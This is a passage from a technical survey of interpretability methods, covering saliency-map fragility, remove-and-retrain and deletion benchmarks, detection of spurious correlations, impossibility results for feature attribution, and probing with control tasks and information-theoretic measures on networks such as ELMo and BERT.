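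In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered the image and kept the network fixed. They searched for changes too small for a person to see that kept the predicted label but changed the map as much as possible, for instance by shifting its centre or concentrating it in a chosen region. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, this produced very different maps for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. A map for one image may therefore not hold for another that looks the same. This fragility is not evidence that a method is unfaithful, because the gradient itself can change sharply over such small steps, as Smilkov and colleagues had found.

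### Removing pixels and retraining

When a test blanks out a map's top-ranked pixels, the network's accuracy may fall partly because the damaged images are unfamiliar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from unfamiliar images rather than lost information.

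The remove-and-retrain benchmark replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains five networks from scratch on each altered data set. The better the ranking, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be. The researchers first tried this on artificial data in which 4 of 16 features were informative, using the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until the 12 useless features were gone.

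The table shows the percentage accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. Birdsnap contains photographs of bird species, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
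| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better on all three data sets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues state that all three methods did worse at every level of removal, but their own figures show this exception. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on Birdsnap, where removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 65.02%, less than two points below the accuracy on untouched photographs.

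A useless ranking should do about as well as a random one, so results this far below random need an explanation. Part of the explanation is that the benchmark ranked pixels by signed score, which put strong evidence against a class at the bottom. When the team squared the scores first, all three methods did slightly better than random. In the randomization test, by contrast, integrated gradients did well only if the scores kept their signs.

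Leaked information may also partly explain these results. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the benchmark's retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. A map that traces an object's outline leaves that outline in the damaged image. The edge filter, which does not depend on any network, also did worse than random, as this explanation would predict.

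SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad use the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps and VarGrad takes their variance. Both tended to remove whole objects. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two methods did so much better than the rest. VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation gave the lowest accuracy on Birdsnap, 5.20%. Marking the main object is probably enough to do well here, as in the occlusion tests, so this result does not contradict the earlier failure.

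The benchmark did not include Grad-CAM, but two later studies tested it on CIFAR-10's small photographs. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods, while integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying its axioms. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found Grad-CAM near the top. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The second study's own method did as well as Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed, so some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its coarse grid.

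### The replacement value

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so many researchers still use the deletion test, which leaves the network unchanged. In *Back to the Baseline* (2024, posted online in December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues ran this test on more than 15 methods and over 2,000 ImageNet images, replacing the deleted pixels with values such as zero, the mean, noise or shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods, including which one came first, changed greatly from one replacement to the next.

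The same happens in a linear model, where each pixel's effect on the output is known exactly. Suppose one pixel has weight 1 and value 6, and another has weight 3 and value 1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 6 and 3 respectively, so the first pixel should rank higher. Adding the same noise $\xi$ to each changes the output by $\xi$ and $3\xi$, so the second pixel should rank higher. Picard and colleagues proved that for linear models, gradient times input and integrated gradients are optimal when the replacement is zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal with uniform noise. The choice of replacement therefore partly determines which method scores best.

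The insertion test, which starts from an image made only of replacement values and adds the top-ranked pixels back, gave steadier rankings. But 80% of its score built up while the images were still far from natural, so the steadiness doesn't show accuracy. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images natural. The team proposed generating a replacement image for each network, chosen to leave the network's second-to-last layer at zero, and this improved the trade-off. The same caution applies to occlusion results for guided backpropagation and LRP, which relied on blurred patches.

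### Planted faults

Researchers don't have to choose a replacement if they build a network with a known fault. In their 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. It classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal present, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. They compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct answer.

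One version was a mask that marked the whole background and none of the animal. Structural similarity to this mask was 0.62 for the gradient, 0.70 for integrated gradients, 0.58 for guided backpropagation and only 0.075 for VarGrad. The other version weighted the mask by the method's own map of the empty background, and every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with VarGrad highest. This second comparison is partly circular, since a method that maps the background the same way every time will match itself. The study presents both comparisons as evidence that the maps reveal the fault, but VarGrad's very low score on the first and high score on the second can hardly both support that conclusion.

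Mislabelled training images were harder to detect. The team flipped 10% of the labels and compared each image's map with the map from a network trained with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. However, the network reached only 93.2% accuracy on its training set, so it may not have memorized many of the wrong labels. If it hadn't, even a faithful map would not have changed much.

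In the same study, 54 people judged whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready for sale, using maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating with gradient or SmoothGrad maps was 2 for a network that relied on image backgrounds and 4 for a sound network. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected networks with other faults, but mainly because they saw wrong predictions and only slightly because of the maps.

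These people were looking for problems in general, but the researchers knew where to look when they scored the maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the case where nobody knows where to look. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same feature to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time.

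They measured how closely each map matched a map that marked only the tag when the tag was present. In each cell below, the first number is for the network that relied on the tag, and the second is for a network that ignored it.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
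| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for the faulty networks, but it also marked the tag most strongly in sound networks. The differences within each cell are more informative than the scores themselves, and most are small. For dogs, the gradient's map matched the tag better when the network did not depend on it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have had little reason to conclude that the network depended on it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

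When the images contained no tag, the similarity between the faulty and sound networks' maps was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. The lower similarity may not be evidence that those three methods reveal the fault, because noisy maps from any two separately trained networks might differ as much. A user who has only the faulty network also could not make this comparison.

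The study also tested 200 people. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about the signal. Those who saw no explanation gave it a median of 4. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies through examples. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure detection of unknown signals, but argued that some explanations may be effective.

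### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, cannot guarantee answers to the questions people usually use them for. SHAP is a popular method based on Shapley values that averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

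The theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness, familiar from integrated gradients, with the average output over the baseline in place of the output for a single baseline image:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

Here $X$ comes from the baseline, which may be one image or a whole data set. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

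The user wants to know how the output changes when one input moves by up to $\delta$, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan. The proof assumes that the baseline extends beyond this neighbourhood and that the model class is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

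One input is enough to see the idea. Take a baseline of 0, an actual value of 1 and two models:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both models' outputs rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input's actual value, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score depends on the output at the baseline, so it doesn't show how the output changes near the actual value. When there are many inputs, the same construction works for any one of them because of linearity.

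Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a user who must decide between two such behaviours from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of a correct decision when the first behaviour holds, and sensitivity the probability when the second does, each taken for the worst model in the class. For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

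A coin toss does equally well, scoring 0.5 on both. The team gives the example of Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on survival. That conclusion may be right, but the values alone do not justify it.

This is a worst-case result, so the methods might do better on trained networks. The team tested that on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output reacted to the feature at all. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data but were no better than guessing on images.

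The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. By the definition of a derivative, the gradient reliably shows whether the output reacts to an input within a small enough neighbourhood. The theorem also does not rule out complete and linear methods when the model is known to be simple, for instance linear. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extends the negative result to some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but it also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail.

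Users can also skip the map and query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input, and the user wants to detect any response of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. A response of that height must have a certain width, so randomly chosen values will eventually hit it. With $n$ queries about one feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability

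$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features considered together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten pixels that might contain a watermark. A whole photograph would take far too many, so the user has to suspect particular pixels beforehand.

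## Probes and control tasks

Probes, like saliency maps, can give convincing results even for networks with random weights.

### From accuracy to encoding

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, studied encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). They reasoned that if a probe can predict the tense of the main verb from this vector, the encoder must be storing readable information about tense. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, likewise used a probe's accuracy to measure the quality of a translation network's vectors.

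This inference can fail because the probe itself learns. The vector for "walk" is recognizable in almost any network, because different words enter the network as different numbers. A probe can therefore learn to answer "verb" whenever it receives that vector, even if nothing else about the vector marks the word as a verb, as Aduah and Meyer (2025) point out in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*. This strategy works well in English. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave each word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper sentences, its most common tag from the training set, and 89.9% of the tags were correct.

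*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, EMNLP 2019) makes a more general argument. If a network's vectors preserve everything in the sentence, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The same is true of the sentence's plain text, so success with a very strong probe does not show that the network has done anything useful with the text.

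Researchers disagreed on how strong a probe should be. Some preferred linear probes, which can find only linearly encoded information. Others used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have one or more hidden layers, because a network might encode useful properties nonlinearly. By 2019, MLP probes were at least as popular as linear ones.

### Encoders with random weights

An early check was to train the same probe on an encoder with random weights. Conneau and colleagues did this for ten tasks, with 100,000 training sentences each. Their best encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions while updating a running summary. The untrained version still received ready-made word vectors, so only the part that combines the words was random.

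The table shows the probes' percentage accuracy on five of the tasks. The simplest baseline averages the word vectors and ignores word order. One trained encoder learned to translate English into German, and the other learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder | Inference encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 86.7 |
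| Singular or plural subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 80.7 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 41.6 |
| Spotting two swapped words | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 65.1 |
| Spotting a replaced word | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 62.1 |

The untrained encoder beat the encoder trained on inference on all ten probing tasks, although inference training produced the best results on practical tasks such as judging sentiment. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture itself must be well suited to representing sentences.

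The result for tense has a simpler explanation. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so the probe does not need to find the main verb. The result for replaced words is harder to explain. On sentences that people had also judged, the probe with the untrained encoder labelled 83% as altered, while people tended to accept too many as unaltered. The team could see no pattern in the probe's mistakes, and training the encoder barely improved its results.

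Zhang and Bowman varied how much data the probe received. The probe's full training set has about 40,000 sentences. The probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted parts of speech and supertags. Supertags are a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table compares an untrained LSTM with a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task | Share of probe data | Untrained | Language model | Most common tag |
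|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the probe's training data, part-of-speech tagging was only about 3 points more accurate with a trained encoder than with an untrained one. With 1% of the data, the gap grew to 20 points, and the untrained encoder did worse than guessing the most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe memorizes combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away from the current one. Untrained encoders did better at this than every trained encoder.

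They concluded that the trained encoders tag accurately because they encode real syntactic information, since neighbouring words are harder to recover from them than from random encoders. The results with little data support this well. But comparing a trained encoder with a random one cannot show how much of the language model's 96.9% tagging accuracy came from the probe, because a probe might memorize less from trained vectors than from random ones and still memorize a great deal.

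### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang measured this directly by giving the probe a second task that has nothing to do with language. For part of speech, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A short sentence could look like this:

| | They | walk | the | dog | but | the | walk | tires | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
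| Real tag | pronoun | verb | article | noun | conjunction | article | noun | verb | pronoun |
| Control tag | noun | article | verb | noun | pronoun | verb | article | noun | conjunction |

The real tag of "walk" changes with its role in the sentence, but its control tag is "article" both times. In symbols, if $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for word $v$, the correct answer for the word $x_i$ at position $i$ is

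$$y_i = C(x_i)$$

Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to how often each one occurs in the real data, so that common tags stay common. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors for both tasks and defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with high selectivity does well on the linguistic task but memorizes arbitrary tags poorly. The measure is now standard enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to report control-task results alongside probe accuracy.

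The control task needs structure, meaning that a word always keeps its tag. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new tag for every occurrence, a probe could have memorized the training sentences but would only have guessed on new ones, like the image classifiers trained on shuffled labels, and every probe would have scored about equally badly. Because the tags are consistent, a probe that has memorized them can also tag those words correctly in new sentences. Its highest possible score is the share of test words that appeared in training, plus correct guesses on the rest.

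The task also needs each word's tag to be chosen independently at random, so that the probe has to learn each word separately. If all verbs shared one control tag, the probe could use similarities between their vectors, and control accuracy would partly measure what the network had learned about grammar.

In a control task, the probe has to recognize each word from its vector, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. High control accuracy means that words are easy to identify and that the probe is strong enough to attach an arbitrary label to each one.

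Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for dependency edges. In a dependency tree, each word points to the word it grammatically depends on, as "the" points to "dog" in "the dog". The real task is to find which word each word points to. For the control, they randomly assigned every word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

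### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a then widely used language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers, using about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a single matrix. The default MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

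| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

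In part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points and control-task accuracy by 21.6 points. The resulting MLP could learn a random tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% tagging accuracy alone is weak evidence of what ELMo has learned. Even the linear probe memorized many of the random tags.

Low selectivity shows what a probe can do, but it doesn't show what the probe did on the real task. The linear probe had nearly the same accuracy as the MLP, which suggests that most of the information the MLP needed was easy to read from the vectors, however the MLP found it. For dependency edges, the MLP with one hidden layer was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. This difference could come from information that ELMo stores less directly, or from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang lean towards the first explanation and accept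 that an MLP may sometimes be the right choice.

The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but the correct figure is 6.6. The paper's table lists 16.7 for the same probe with dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training to prevent overfitting. At 6.6, the bilinear probe is still more selective than the MLPs, but by a much smaller margin.

Dropout was the most common way to keep probes from becoming too powerful. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly lowered the selectivity of the part-of-speech MLPs, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. For dependency edges, it raised the smaller MLP's selectivity only from −0.7 to 0.7. Probes can apparently still memorize the vocabulary when many of their units are randomly dropped during training.

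With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the part-of-speech MLP still had an accuracy of 97.2%, but its control accuracy fell to 80.6% and its selectivity rose to 16.6. The 10-unit MLP has about 11,000 weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe, yet it memorized more, so the number of weights alone does not determine how selective a probe is.

Training on fewer sentences also helped for part of speech but lowered accuracy too much for dependency edges. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the smaller MLP's selectivity on dependency edges to 6.2. None of these methods worked over a wide range of settings. Hewitt and Liang state that their chosen settings always gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout, but the bilinear probe's selectivity was 7.9 with their setting and 16.7 with dropout, at nearly the same accuracy.

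The two kinds of part-of-speech probe also made different mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", while the linear probes were better at names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the MLPs often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLPs separately detected that the word was a name and that it looked plural, then combined the two. If so, the probes, not the network, combined this information, and their output was not faithful to the network. Hewitt and Liang based this on reading the errors and did not test it further.

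### Comparing layers

Researchers often used probes to find where a network stores a property. Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes are more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second. One was *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), which compared layers with linear probes. Hewitt and Liang also found higher accuracy on the first layer, but they found higher selectivity on the second. Their third network keeps ELMo's input word vectors but passes them through an untrained LSTM.

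| Vectors | Part of speech, linear | Selectivity | Dependency edges, bilinear | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

From the first layer to the second, part-of-speech accuracy falls by 0.6 points, but control accuracy falls by 6.0, from 71.2 to 65.2. The first layer is closer to the input, so individual words are easier to identify there. A probe may use the identity of each word to guess its tag, which could explain the first layer's slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy even if that layer doesn't represent parts of speech any better.

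Hewitt and Liang report that the second layer has consistently higher selectivity than the first across all probes and both tasks. But in their results for the bilinear probe, the first layer's selectivity is slightly higher (6.7 versus 6.2). The first layer is also 5.2 points more accurate on dependency edges, so the case for the second layer is weak on that task.

Higher selectivity also does not prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity rises whenever words become harder to identify, even if the layer contains no additional grammatical information. Aduah and Meyer's results for language models tested on six African languages are ambiguous in the same way. Selectivity was low in the early layers and peaked in the deeper ones, which they interpreted as a sign that syntactic information concentrates there. Part of the rise could instead come from words being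 harder to identify in the deeper layers.

The comparison with the untrained LSTM is more useful. A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained LSTM, but words are harder to identify in the second layer, so the probe there probably relies on something else that ELMo has learned. The similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that the layer has learned nothing about parts of speech.

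Low or negative selectivity also does not show that a property is missing. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity for the length and depth of dependencies rose steadily during the training of two language models but stayed negative throughout. These properties depend heavily on context, while the control labels depend only on the word, so the control task was easier. Selectivity therefore depends on the relative difficulty of the two tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are also uninformative when the training and test words do not overlap, because memorizing tags then does not help the probe.

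### Published conclusions that the critique weakens

Hewitt and Liang weakened the case for drawing conclusions about a network from a probe's accuracy, especially in studies that used large MLPs or compared layers. They did not repeat earlier studies with control tasks or show that the conclusions of those studies were false.

Belinkov and colleagues used a probe with one hidden layer, typically of 500 units, and a dropout rate of 0.5. These settings are close to those that were unselective on ELMo. They found that the first layer of a translation encoder gave better part-of-speech and morphology results than the second. They concluded that lower layers capture word structure better, and suggested that higher layers focus more on meaning. The critique weakens both claims, because words may be easier to identify in the first layer.

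Belinkov and colleagues reported similar trends with a linear probe, but the problem remains because ELMo's layers also differed in selectivity with linear probes. Another reason for doubt is that part-of-speech accuracy in one of Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders was 93.8% in the first layer and 90.3% in the second, so the architecture alone can make the first layer score higher.

The team also found that encoders that process words letter by letter gave better results than encoders that treat each word as a unit. This conclusion is safer because the advantage in Arabic part-of-speech tagging was largest, at 37.6 points, for words that did not occur in the training data, and the probe cannot have memorized tags for those words.

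Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, used a two-layer MLP to probe ELMo, BERT and two other networks. They compared each result with the same probe's result on vectors that ignore context. With ELMo, context added 15.4 points for labelling phrases and 13.6 for labelling dependencies, but only 4.7 and 1.0 points on two data sets about the meaning of a verb's arguments, such as whether the subject was aware of the action. They concluded that these networks encode syntax more than higher-level meaning.

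The critique weakens this ranking, because the ranking assumes that the probe contributes about equally to each task. The context-free vectors control for memorizing single words but not for learning combinations of neighbouring words. A probe given the context-free vectors of two neighbours on each side reached 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies and part of speech, but fell further short of ELMo on the more semantic tasks. Some of the syntactic gain may therefore reflect how much a probe can learn from nearby words.

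The critique does much less to weaken the claim that ELMo learned something about sentence structure. Tenney and colleagues also tested a version of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors, and found that the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the improvement. Full ELMo's performance also dropped much less than the random version's when the two words in a dependency were far apart.

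Conneau and colleagues, who used MLPs with 50 to 200 hidden units, concluded that encoders capture a wide range of linguistic properties. The critique applies here only to the general inference from accuracy to stored information, because Hewitt and Liang's control tasks label single words, while these probes classify whole sentences. For tense and number, Conneau and colleagues also used different target words in the training and test sentences, and linear probes performed nearly as well as the MLPs. The untrained encoder in their study is stronger evidence against reading the results as showing that the encoders acquired these properties through training.

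## What survived the control-task critique

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks raised the question of whether a probe reads a property from a network's vectors or learns the task itself. Some researchers replied that the distinction is meaningless, others replaced accuracy with a better measure, and still others asked whether the network uses the property.

### Information in the vectors and in the sentence

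In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treat a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a word's tag $T$ and its vector $R$. This is the entropy $H(T)$, the uncertainty about the tag in bits, minus $H(T \mid R)$, the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known.

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because it depends on the true probabilities. A probe $q$ gives an estimate, its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, which is never smaller than the true value. Therefore

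$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A probe that predicts better brings the estimate closer to the true value but can't push it past that value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. In their view, learning the task and finding the linguistic structure are the same thing, since any rule that works on new vectors must use information in those vectors.

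A separate theorem compares the vectors with the sentence $S$. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and processing cannot add information, so

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text. The same is true of an untrained network that also produces different vectors for every sentence. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for both networks and reveal something about the language but nothing about either network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, though they do not define ease of extraction.

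Their experiments show why it matters. They trained deep MLP probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages, keeping the best of 50 models for each estimate. They compared the results with those from fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. The table shows the estimated uncertainty about part of speech, in bits, for four of the languages.

| Language | Without a vector | With fastText | With BERT | BERT's gain |
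|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

The estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages. In theory this is impossible, because a word's BERT vector also identifies the word. The probes had not extracted all the information with the training data available. So even a very powerful probe partly measures how easy the information is to extract.

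Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. A lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task as well as any probe can. They add that a more accurate probe should mislead researchers less often, but this argument is weak for part of speech on ELMo, where the MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe.

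Other researchers kept some form of control. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that a probing method is easy to game if it ignores the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) starts from the same information theory as Pimentel and colleagues but recommends choosing probes with a randomized control rather than by cross-entropy alone. It also shows that randomizing the labels and randomizing the vectors are equivalent controls.

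### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can extract information from vectors. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct tag, sending that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9, 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when $p$ is 0.01.

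Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. In the online code, Alice never sends the probe's weights. She sends a first block of $n_1$ tags without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags:

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(\text{tag}_j \mid \text{vector}_j)}$$

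Here $q_b$ is the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$, and $m$ is the number of blocks. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

The total depends on both how quickly the probe learns and how well it does in the end. Suppose Alice has to send 100 labels with four possible values. In one task, the probe finds a simple rule after 10 examples, while in the other it has to learn the labels piece by piece.

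| Labels sent | Probability of the correct label, simple rule | Bits | Probability of the correct label, piece by piece | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 21–40 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 41–100 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Total | | 34 | | 69 |

Both probes end up equally good, but the second task takes twice as many bits.

Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks on ELMo, using the unselective MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before they incorporate any context. In each pair below, the first number is for the real task and the second for the control task.

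| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

Sending the tags without any prediction would take about 5.1 million bits. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to send. Words with similar vectors often share a real tag, so the probe can generalize from a few examples, but it has to learn each word's random tag separately.

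A different method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and gave similar results. It also removes units the probe does not need. In probes of layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real task but only to 272 and 260 for the control task.

The bit counts were also more stable. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task in 8 of 10 probe settings, while the real task always needed fewer bits. Control tags depend only on the word, so they are more predictable on layer 0 than real tags, which depend on context that layer 0 lacks. The control tags are still harder to learn, but Voita and Titov go too far when they call accuracy wrong in those eight settings.

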